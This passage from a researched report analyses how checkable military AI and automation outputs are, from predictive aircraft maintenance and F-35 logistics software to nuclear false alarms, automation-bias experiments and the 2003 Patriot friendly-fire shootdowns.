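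An early Navy trial illustrates a typical failure at this level. When the Navy first demonstrated predictive maintenance aboard a ship, the crew did not act on the prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. After the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, the sailors acted on more of the prompts in a second demonstration on the same ship. The mistakes wasted time and reduced the crew's trust, but the sailors could ignore a bad prompt, and the errors were found soon enough for engineers to fix them.

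Some maintenance errors are more serious. GAO describes an Apache attack helicopter whose sensors detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within a few hours. An Army commander said the detection might have saved two lives and the aircraft. A missed alert in such a case could lead to a crash and irreversible harm.

The low rank can still make sense because predictive maintenance normally adds to existing inspections, so a crew is no worse off if the software misses a fault. That changes once a service uses the forecasts to cut scheduled work. The Navy has used them to adjust the maintenance intervals for main gearboxes and other parts on its H-1 helicopters, with estimated savings of $100 million over five years. If a wrong forecast lengthened such an interval, the software would create a danger that the old schedule had prevented. Officials told GAO that it was especially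 important not to set aside safety-critical preventive work.

### What deployed systems have achieved

The US services report substantial gains:

- The Army credits predictive maintenance with avoiding four serious aircraft accidents. It also estimates that it avoided $215 million in costs on Black Hawk helicopters over six years.
- The Marine Corps reports that its amphibious assault vehicles spent 32% less time out of action after 18 months.
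- The Navy estimates that it avoided 29 emergency landings by replacing faulty helicopter parts such as cracked bearings.
- The Navy also reports about 80% fewer "physiological episodes", in which a pilot's performance suffers from a problem such as too little oxygen, after it began monitoring F/A-18 jets in 2019.

The services reported these figures themselves, and GAO found that the services generally had no measures for testing whether predictive maintenance worked. Army aviation officials could cite successes but lacked the data to show that the method had caused them. Twenty years after the Pentagon's first policy on predictive maintenance, the services still did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts.

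GAO reported that the services had carried out nine of its 16 recommendations by January 2026. The Navy now has a dashboard that tracks results. The Army, the Air Force and the Marine Corps still had open recommendations to set measurable goals and monitor their results, and the Army expected to develop its measures in 2027. This weakens one argument for the low rank, that outcomes can soon show whether a maintenance model was right, because they can do so only if someone records and compares them.

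PANDA, for example, is widely deployed, but there is little public evidence of its accuracy. In 2023 the Air Force made it the official system for predictive maintenance. Hardin's *Rapid Sustainment Office's CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit* reports that by then it covered 16 types of aircraft and routinely generated more than 30,000 recommendations and alerts, but that count doesn't show how often they were right. C3 AI says PANDA monitors 3,110 aircraft, but it describes sensor-based models for only three types: the B-1B bomber, the C-5 transport and the KC-135 tanker.

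Air Force officials gave GAO modest figures for the savings from predictive maintenance on some of these aircraft: $5 million over two years on ten B-1 bombers, and $1.2 million in less than two years on eight C-5s. In late 2023, an Air Force team studied why units were not making full use of PANDA. Kline's *ATAC seeks to improve the utilization of PANDA* reports that the team's proposals included a pilot programme, better criteria for choosing parts and clearer measures of success. The Air Force has since raised the ceiling on C3 AI's contract from $100 million to $450 million, and work can continue until October 2029. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Air Force $450M AI Contract* mentions a possible gain of up to 25% in aircraft availability, but this is a hope rather than a measured result.

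By August 2026, some Air Force programmes used predictive maintenance, but officials said most of the service's AI work on maintenance and supply was still experimentation or market research. DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026) reports that software already helps maintain engines for the T-38 trainer and the C-130 transport. The Air Force is testing tools that identify which F-16 parts are most likely to ground the jet. It also plans to bring AI-enabled maintenance to the B-52, a nuclear-capable bomber, within a year.

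Some newer projects use different kinds of AI. Officials are interested in language models that could find weak points in supply chains, and the KC-46 tanker team uses AI to analyse airworthiness documents and highlight abnormalities for engineers, who can still check the highlighted passages against the documents. Brigadier General William Ottati, who oversees buying transport and tanker aircraft, told reporters that he asks vendors where their data comes from, because bad data will produce bad answers.

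### The software that grounded working F-35s

Faulty records have caused problems in the F-35 fighter's Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which handles maintenance, supply and mission planning. The problems did not come from an AI model's predictions, but predictive models depend on the same kind of records.

Certain F-35 parts have an electronic file that tracks data such as how much longer the part can stay in service. Under F-35 policy, an aircraft may fly only if ALIS, its logistics system, holds a complete set of these files. Maurer (2020) told Congress in *F-35 Sustainment* that users at all five bases GAO visited had found files that were wrong, corrupt or missing. ALIS then signalled that the aircraft should be grounded, often when crews knew that the parts were safe and correctly installed. One base had up to 400 such problems a week during a six-month period in 2019.

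Two bases had started to measure how long ALIS problems kept aircraft on the ground. One lost 16,221 hours in a year, or 2% of possible flight hours, and the other lost 3,264 hours, or 0.5%. Both figures leave out the times when commanders chose to fly anyway. At one base, leaders commonly released aircraft with more than 20 bad files.

People did catch the errors, as the low rank assumes they will, but checking took a lot of staff time. Staff at one base estimated they spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year tracking by hand what ALIS should have recorded. Users also warned that squadrons that kept dismissing false alerts could end up dismissing a real one, which is the opposite of automation bias.

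The Pentagon began replacing ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN) in 2020, but the handover has been slow. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office, describes a plan to move the software to ODIN in releases every six months, with the third due in late summer 2026. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin received a $47.6 million order that included work on the transition, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* (2026). Two months later, the Pentagon showed auditors that it had a process for measuring how ODIN affects the fleet, and GAO closed a recommendation it had made in *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020).

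The F-35 fleet's readiness has fallen sharply, but the support software does not seem to be the main cause. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time in which the aircraft could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025. The F-35 programme office named slow depot repairs and difficulty buying parts as root causes. Its officials also said that maintainers waited until parts ran out before ordering more, instead of using the available data to predict when to order. Failing to use prediction can therefore reduce readiness too, and a ranking that considers only the risks of AI will miss this.

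### Errors that spread beyond one aircraft

A mistake in shared software can affect every aircraft that uses it, as the ALIS files did, while a mechanic's mistake normally affects only one. For predictive AI, the risk of a fleet-wide error is still hypothetical. But if PANDA overestimates a part's useful life, every crew that relies on it will keep the part too long, and if it underestimates that life, they will all want replacements at once. Air Force officials told GAO's auditors that there were no extra spare parts to support predictive maintenance on the KC-135 tanker.

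Average losses can hide this danger. Suppose a base has 20 bombers and each has a 5% chance of being out of action on a given day. If the causes are independent, the chance that ten or more are out of action is roughly one in 90 million. If the only cause is a software error that grounds all 20 at once, the chance is one in 20. The average is one grounded bomber a day in both cases, but only the shared error has a realistic chance of leaving the base with no bombers.

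Corrupted data could cause such an error. Data has been corrupted by accident, as the F-35 files show. Some argue that an adversary could also alter the records deliberately, so that a model overlooks worn parts or rejects good ones. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* reports that cyber tests in fiscal year 2025 found further weaknesses in the programme, and recommends verifying fixes in ALIS before moving its software to ODIN. These weaknesses make an attack harder to dismiss, though they are not evidence that one has happened. Inspection is a good defence when the damage is visible, but less so when a mechanic has to rely on the same records.

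### Nuclear readiness and signals to a rival

*Left of Launch*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists logistics and maintenance among four priority areas for AI in the US nuclear enterprise. All four are far removed from a launch decision. But CSIS warns that senior decision-makers may not immediately recognise some uses of AI, and that machine learning could become part of the logistics systems that nuclear forces depend on.

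One worry is that if a program wrongly reports that missiles or submarines are in good condition, leaders may count on weapons that would not work. This differs from the case McDonnell and colleagues considered, in which maintenance AI does make weapons readier. If leaders discovered the mistake in the report during a crisis, they could doubt their ability to retaliate, which would add to the pressure to act early.

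The usual safeguards also work less well for missiles. An aircraft engine runs often, so a bad forecast soon becomes obvious. A missile may wait for years without being fired, and each test launch uses one up. Suppose a military believes its missiles are 95% reliable when the true figure is 80%. If it fires four a year, there is a 41% chance that all four will succeed in a given year, which would give it little reason to doubt its estimate.

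Some have argued that maintenance AI could create false confidence in nuclear missiles. The F-35 is a milder, non-nuclear example of misleading reliability data. Pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight, which could have severe consequences in combat. DOT&E reports that ALIS cannot log these resets automatically and that pilots have tended to under-report them, so the official reliability figures do not accurately reflect the problem. A predictive model trained on those figures would be inaccurate in the same way.

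Supply movements could also mislead an adversary. The Air Force wants to use its predictive tools to send parts in advance to where it will need them and to choose the most reliable aircraft for a deployment. During a tense month, a program might recommend moving bomber and tanker parts to bases near the adversary because the parts there are due to wear out. The adversary's satellites would show the shipments but not the reason for them, and its analysts might conclude that the United States was preparing for war.

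This scenario is also a matter of argument, and human planners could make the same mistake without AI. Software could make it more likely by recommending many shipments that each make sense, without anyone considering how they look together. But shipping parts takes days, so an officer who knows about the crisis has time to stop the shipments. This makes the risk easier to control than a false missile warning, if someone is responsible for reviewing the shipments together.

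### Exceptions to the low rank

Defenders of the low rank can reply that these cases justify exceptions but not moving the whole tier. Most maintenance alerts concern a truck, a pump or an engine that someone can inspect. Treating all maintenance tools like nuclear warning software would use up reviewers' time and delay those that may prevent crashes. It would make more sense to add safeguards where the failure is hard to observe, where one error could disable a whole force, or where a rival might misread the result.

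Since 2022, the US Navy has required predictive maintenance on ships and submarines where it is feasible, cost-effective and beneficial, but the policy permits exclusions for nuclear propulsion and ballistic missile systems. GAO gives no reason for the exclusions, which may reflect older engineering rules rather than concern about AI. The question of exclusions could also arise in Air Force policy, because Hardin describes PANDA as expandable to missiles.

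The reply is persuasive for the alert that a mechanic receives, but less so for the summaries that officers build from thousands of alerts. C3 AI lists leaders who plan deployments among PANDA's users, alongside engineers and maintainers. A mechanic sent to check a pump can easily find an error in the forecast, but a commander who relies partly on that forecast to count available bombers cannot inspect every pump, and the commander's decision is no longer about maintenance. An exception for only missiles and submarines would not cover that count, so the safeguards have to depend on who uses the forecast as well as on which machine it describes.

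## Why does it matter whether an output can be checked?

An output is checkable if a person can test it against independent evidence before acting on it. A mechanic can check a forecast about a pump by inspecting the pump, but a commander who relies on thousands of such forecasts cannot check most of them.

No single author sets out the whole case for ranking military AI by how well people can check it. Several authors supply parts of it, which combine as follows:

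1. AI systems will make errors that developers have not found in advance. Hruby and Miller point out that tests to collect data for warning systems are few and expensive.
2. An error leads to disaster only if every safeguard misses it. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, define the risk of accidental nuclear escalation in this way.
3. To catch an error, a person needs something to compare the output with and enough time to compare them. Lin's conditions for safer use include both.
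4. During a nuclear alert, either may be missing. Saltini argues that opaque models are especially hard to verify under time pressure. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, adds that leaders may not know that AI shaped the intelligence in front of them, and may have no time to ask.
5. If two uses have similar stakes and error rates, the one whose errors are harder to catch therefore belongs in a higher tier.

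The conclusion is an inference from the other steps, and Lin's list of conditions comes closest to it.

### At leisure, in a hurry or not at all

| Output | What a person could check it against | Time for the check |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that a pump is wearing out | The pump | Hours or days |
| The track of a possible missile | A different kind of sensor, or the raw data | Seconds or minutes |
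| A forecast that an enemy intends to attack | Nothing decisive until the enemy acts | More time may not help |
| An opaque model's recommendation | The facts it used, but not its reasoning | More time helps only with the facts |
| A shot that a weapon has already fired | The result | None before the harm |

Officers can in principle check a missile track, but they have only seconds or minutes to do it. With an hour, they could confirm or reject it. An hour would help them much less with a forecast of an enemy's intentions, because the enemy may not have decided yet. Analysts can score such forecasts afterwards, and a long record of success would be a reason to trust the next one, but nuclear crises are too rare to provide that record.

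One event can produce several kinds of output, and sensors can check only some of them. In March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, involved four missile launches. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that one missile appeared to be on a path that could reach the United States. The launches were real, so a second sensor would have confirmed them. Further tracking could show where the missile was heading, but no sensor could show why the Soviet Union had fired it.

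The time available for checking also depends on the weapon. In October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, at four in the morning to report a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. A radar had actually picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom later said the call made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), from the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. That same autumn, he argued against launching missiles quickly in response to electronic warnings. The Archive (2019) quotes his view that the warning systems were "just not good enough".

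### A simple model of the harm

The argument can be written as a formula:

expected harm = number of outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × loss per uncaught error

The catch rate is the chance that a check finds an error before anyone acts on it. Suppose a program produces 1,000 outputs a year, 2% of them are wrong, and each uncaught error costs $1 million. These figures and the catch rates below are invented for illustration, and real catch rates can only come from experiments.

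| Check | Catch rate | Uncaught errors a year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At leisure | 95% | 1 | $1 million |
| In a hurry | 50% | 10 | $10 million |
| None | 0% | 20 | $20 million |

A hurried check could fall anywhere between the top and bottom rows, depending on how many errors it catches. The lack of time hardly matters if the check still catches nearly all of them, but if it catches almost none, the output is in practice uncheckable, regardless of what the procedures require.

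In this example, checking changes the expected loss by a factor of 20, but the loss from a single error can vary far more, from a wasted pump to a destroyed city. So the catch rate alone cannot determine the tiers.

The closest published equivalent of the model is Saltini and Pan's. They borrow the event tree from civil nuclear safety, where engineers map the sequences of failures that could end in an accident and estimate the probability of each. Their example begins with an AI system that hallucinates a threat. Backup systems may correct the data automatically. If they don't, operators may compare the report with the original sensor data. If the operators also miss the error, it passes into the strike recommendations.

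If the backup systems miss one such error in 100 and the operators miss one in ten, one in 1,000 will get through, provided the two failures are unrelated. But operators who relax because the automatic check found nothing will miss more than one in ten of the errors that reach them. Saltini and Pan accept that their method has trouble with human and organisational causes like this one.

The formula also leaves out cases where people reject a correct output. An officer who dismissed every missile warning would catch every false alarm but would also ignore a real attack. A full assessment would have to add the expected harm from such rejections.

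Four things should raise the catch rate without simply making people more dismissive:

- time to make the comparison before the deadline for acting
- independent evidence that does not share the source of the error
- enough expertise to recognise an implausible result and know where to look next
- authority to say no, because an officer who notices an error but must pass it on has not stopped it

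### Why a second sensor matters so much

Almost everything a warning system picks up is harmless. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by the US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), counts the conferences that American command posts held between January 1979 and June 1980. Of these, 3,703 were routine, on matters such as natural heat sources and changes to the sensors, and 147 dealt with detections that might have threatened North America. Officers called four higher-level conferences to assess a threat, and never called the last kind, which would have brought in the president.

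When real attacks are so rare, most alarms from even an excellent sensor will be false. Suppose one assessed event in a million is a real attack. A satellite detects 99.9% of attacks and raises a false alarm for one in 10,000 other events, and a radar has the same accuracy. The table shows the results for ten billion such events.

| Result | Real attacks | Other events | Chance that it is an attack |
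|---|---|---|---|
| Before any alarm | 10,000 | 9,999,990,000 | One in a million |
| The satellite raises an alarm | 9,990 | About 1,000,000 | About 1% |
| The radar does too, and its errors are independent | 9,980 | About 100 | About 99% |
| The radar does too, but it repeats 10% of the satellite's false alarms | 9,980 | About 100,000 | About 9% |

The satellite's alarm makes an attack about 10,000 times more likely, but an attack was so unlikely to begin with that the chance is still only about 1%. The independent radar raises it to 99%.

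Most of that gain disappears if the two sensors share some of their errors. If the radar repeats 10% of the satellite's false alarms, the chance of an attack is only 9%, although the officers see the same two alarms. If it repeats just 1% of them, the chance is about 50%. Two displays that draw on one computer, or two AI models trained on the same data, could easily share more errors than that.

If the satellite raises an alarm but the independent radar detects nothing, the chance of an attack falls to about one in 100,000. This holds only after enough time has passed for missiles to come within the radar's view. Before then, detecting nothing is not evidence, so officers may have to wait several minutes for the check that would reassure them.

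The estimate also depends on how likely officers thought an attack was before the alarm. If they believed during a crisis that one event in 1,000 was a real attack, they would put the chance of an attack at about 91% after the satellite's alarm alone. They would then have less reason to wait for the radar, even though the satellite's sensor would be no more accurate than in peacetime.

### Four false alarms

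On 5 October 1960, the new American warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet attack with a stated certainty of 99.9%. The report went to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) explains that the radar had detected the moon rising over the horizon. It was right that a large object was there, in a place where Soviet missiles could have appeared, but wrong that the object was an attack.

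The staff had at least one clue that the alarm was false, because the system had not predicted any points of impact. Both NORAD and the bomber command treated it as false, according to an official history published by the National Security Archive. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* shows that the staff also used outside expertise. An engineer was woken at home to hear the signals described over the telephone, while bombers stood ready on the runways. Wright found that some accounts describe a calm check and others something near panic. None of these accounts gives the exact length of the check. The system's designers had not thought of the moon, so no checklist could have covered it, but engineers fixed the problem within weeks.

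The alarm of 9 November 1979 looked much more like a real attack because it came from software written to simulate one. The simulated data somehow passed from a test into the live display at NORAD and appeared simultaneously at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. All three command posts were showing the same data, so their agreement was not independent evidence of an attack. Officers checked the display against the radars and satellites, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that neither showed any missiles.

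That took about six minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. By then, bomber crews had boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. The group's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that relations with Moscow were fairly calm, which made the staff sceptical from the start.

Such a check can leave little time, as one well-known story shows. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was told by telephone one night that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, and then that there were 2,200. He was a minute from calling President Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates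 them to June 1980.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at about 2:26 a.m., when a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. A faulty 46-cent chip was inserting the digit 2 at random into messages that normally reported zero missiles.

Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the command posts recognised the error "within minutes". The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts had received different numbers. The check worked because some sensors sent their data directly to every command post, bypassing the faulty equipment at NORAD. NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts.

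Meanwhile, bomber crews had started their engines. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the procedure was under way. Three days later, engineers recreated the fault and set off another alarm. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, records that some crews started their engines again. Strategic Air Command then told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

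Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war. GAO later testified to Congress that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, because the alarms led crews to prepare for take-off, but a nuclear launch would have needed many further decisions by senior leaders.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported first one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided in less than five minutes that the alarm was false. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* describes the decision as largely a guess. Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellites. Ground radars would have been a better check, but they could not confirm that nothing was coming until some minutes later, as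 Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* explains. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

The computer had already sent the alarm to the general staff when Petrov told his superiors that he thought it was false. In a popular version of the story, he instead prevented a war by not reporting the alarm. The Russian-language outlet RTVI repeats this version in a summary of an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando, who sees human doubt as a safeguard. Petrov's judgement was good, but it was probably not the only thing preventing a war, because several levels of command stood above him and Soviet plans at the time probably required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before any launch.

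Petrov compared the alarm with how he expected the United States to attack, which is weaker evidence than radar data. The same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real five-missile attack. In 1979 and 1980, by contrast, officers could look at sensor data that the fault had not affected.

People caught all four errors, but this is weak evidence that they would catch the next one. Even if they missed half of all such errors, they would still catch four in a row one time in 16. The record may also be biased towards errors that were caught, because if a missed one had led to war, there might be no historians left to record it.

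### Can an explanation replace independent evidence?

An AI system that explained its warning might help officers who can't get a second source in time, but such explanations are hard to produce. Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that the transparent, understandable systems needed for early warning did not yet exist. Saltini wrote in 2025 that researchers could make some of a model's reasoning visible, but that no technique could do this for large, complex models without reducing performance somewhat.

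Even a perfect explanation of how a system got from its input to its output doesn't show whether the input was real. In 1979 the input was a simulated attack, and a faithful explanation would have given a consistent account of the launches, trajectories and likely targets. The officers had to look at the sensors to find out whether the missiles existed.

In the two-sensor example, suppose the system can give a convincing explanation for 99% of its correct alarms and 90% of its false ones. A convincing explanation then raises the probability that an attack is under way from about 1% to about 1.1%, while the independent radar raised it to 99%.

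Explanations are more useful when the error arises inside the system. After June 1980, NORAD added programs that trace each message through its preparation and confirm that the numbers sent match the numbers received, which would expose a chip that turns zeros into twos. An explanation can also help people decide what to check. If the Thule system had reported one very large object rising slowly over Norway, somebody might have thought of the moon sooner and could have confirmed it independently with a table of moonrise times.

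A language model's written explanation is less reliable than a trace of this kind, because the same model generates it and may introduce new errors. Reading it also takes time that an officer could spend telephoning a radar station. These points rest on reasoning and old accidents, not on experiments with officers and modern AI. They suggest that a good explanation should help an officer check the output faster without replacing the check.

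### Can a hurried check be worse than none?

A weak check may do harm by making people feel safe. Saltini and Pan argue that promises to keep a human in the loop create a false sense of security because they don't guarantee any particular level of risk. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, expressed a similar worry in 1979, writing that false alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". Harold Brown, the defense secretary, assured President Carter in 1980 that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible step. The political scientist Scott Sagan later replied that officers might have reacted more dangerously if the alarms had come during a serious crisis or a Soviet missile test.

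A check reduces harm if everything else stays the same, but it may also lead people to use the system more. Suppose a hurried check catches half of the errors. If commanders feel reassured and use the system for three times as many decisions, the number of uncaught errors rises by 50%. In general, the check does more harm than good if use grows by a factor of more than 1 ÷ (1 − catch rate). This threshold is two for a check that catches half of the errors and ten for one that catches 90%.

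The reply is that the danger comes from overestimating how reliable the check is, so a military should correct that estimate and keep the check. In 1979 and 1980, the officers would have had only the false numbers on their screens if they had not hurriedly compared them with other data. Hruby and Miller also report that specialists consider people and machines together more reliable than machines alone, despite the problems of misplaced trust.

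Commanders can also limit themselves to reversible steps until a warning has been checked. For example, they can have bomber crews start their engines, then switch them off if the alarm proves false. After the alarms of June 1980, the Pentagon required NORAD's commander to determine that the country was under attack before forces went beyond basic precautions. Even precautions carry some risk, because a rival may see them. Reporters asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert with their own, and a US defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

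The reply works well for a warning system that a state already has and will keep using. It is weaker when officials cite a hurried check as the reason for adopting a new tool, because they could decide not to adopt it. Their decision then depends on the share of errors they expect operators to catch. If they plan for 90% and operators catch only 50%, five times as many errors will get through as the officials had accepted.

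## Do people catch machine errors when time is short?

Researchers can measure how many errors people catch by deliberately giving them wrong advice. They have rarely done this with soldiers, and the main experiment with a military task does not isolate the effect of time. Accident investigations supply some of the missing evidence because they record what crews could check before they had to act.

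### Identifying aircraft in seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify military aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants first practised on five pictures with no time limit and got feedback after each answer. Then, in each of ten test rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

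After most answers, a "team member" offered a second opinion, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The researchers chose at random whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its advice was correct.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. Their reliance on the AI rose and then fell with their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for those with the lowest scores, peaked at 25% for people with a modest background and fell to 16% for those with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People who got every practice picture right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared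 with over 25% for those who got none right.

The advice was often correct, so switching was not always a mistake. This means the curve shows who relies on an AI but can't show who catches its errors. People also switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds seem to have combined the shorter time limit with more heavily hidden aircraft, and either change could explain the difference.

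### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to show that the AI was wrong.

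When the AI gave wrong advice, cadets had an 8.3% chance of switching to the wrong answer, and civilians had an 18.2% chance. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, AI background, and trust in AI. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they were told the AI had finished its testing, so they responded to evidence of quality.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were all American, while the civilians came from nine countries and took part three years earlier. The civilians also averaged 52% when practicing, barely better than guessing, while the cadets averaged 77%.

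A figure of about 92% probably overstates the share of the AI's errors that the cadets caught, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which a cadet was already wrong and the AI agreed. That cadet had no reason to switch, so the error got through without counting as automation bias. The paper counts 516 rounds with AI advice, close to the 524 or so expected if such rounds were included, given 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions.

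The participants also had the advantage of making their own identification before they saw the advice, whereas a missile-defence operator usually sees the machine's label first.

### Doctors and pilots given wrong advice

*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews evidence from medicine and aviation and finds that professionals can also be misled by machine errors. In a randomised study across 13 US states, clinicians diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. An accurate AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, but a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. In another experiment, researchers corrupted a program that interprets heart tracings, and trainee doctors' accuracy fell from 57% to 48%.

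The clinicians in the first study were not under the usual time pressure of a clinic, so extra time alone would not eliminate automation bias, although it may reduce it. Stein also cites experiments in which time pressure changed how people chose between risky options, mainly when they could lose something. Those experiments did not involve advice from a machine.

Some pilots had said that they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but they did so when the alert came in a flight simulator. Asking officers what they would do is therefore a poor way for a military to learn how often they catch machine errors.

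### How Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft

Patriot crews can run the system in semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, or in automatic mode, with a human on the loop.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the following sequence:

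1. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at it.
2. The computer had applied very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The Tornado met them as it began its descent.
3. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. No answer came. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had probably lost power without alerting the aircrew, and the battery lacked the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used.
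4. The crew had about one minute to decide. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.
5. The crew fired, and both men in the Tornado died.

The crew's check was a poor one because it relied on the missing IFF reply, which was already among the characteristics the computer used to identify hostile missiles. A fuller picture of the airspace would have been a more independent check, and the inquiry thought it would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. Waiting would probably also have helped, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

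After this accident, commanders tried to create time for a second look. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone readied them. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) explains how this failed on 2 April. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the accidents.

Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare to fire. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot. By this account, nobody approved the shot, although the crews formally had the final say.

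US Central Command gave a different account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces from a press report. In that account, the battery mistook the jet itself for a missile, and the air-defence headquarters then labelled the jet's path as a missile track. In both accounts, a second level of command did not stop the error.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, pointed out that real targets were rare. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the campaign, while Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The units wrongly fired on only two friendly flights, about one in 20,000, but those mistakes made up 18% of their 11 engagements. The US Army Research Laboratory called the 18% rate unacceptable.

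### Was it the crew or the design?

Hawley attributes the crews' unwarranted trust in the system to Army training, which was too brief and relied on rote drills. According to an Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had declined.

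Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, looks for the causes earlier, in how the military buys software. Contractors typically write it to fixed requirements, and the soldiers who will use it can comment only near the end, when changes are expensive. The Army fielded one early Patriot interface even though, Hawley told Ding, it was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings.

The Tornado case supports both explanations. A more sceptical crew might have waited, but the broad criteria, the missing codes and the faulty IFF would have misled them too. Better training would not have supplied the missing information. If investigators attribute the whole accident to automation bias, they may overestimate how much a more careful operator could have done in that minute.

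### What the Navy does differently

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships much as Patriot defends ground forces. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare the two in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| | Army Patriot, around 2003 | Navy Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Can it fire without approval? | Yes, in automatic mode | Yes, in one of its modes |
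| Normal practice | Guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default | Several sailors help identify a track, even when the system is in an automatic mode |
| Training | Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system | Crews learned that equipment such as IFF may fail |
| Best-known error | Units acted on false missile tracks in 2003 | The USS Vincennes crew overlooked correct information in 1988 |

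The Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to the CSET study, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

The comparison shows that organisations can use similar technology in very different ways, and that a preference for human judgement does not prevent disasters. It cannot show which approach is safer, because the two services defend different things in different surroundings and have had too few accidents to compare error rates. The study also does not cover the effects of time pressure and stress.

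A Navy training manual from 1991 suggests the difference may shrink when time is short. It advises crews to have other units examine an aircraft that gives no IFF reply, but if there is no time, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following this rule could have shot down the Tornado too.

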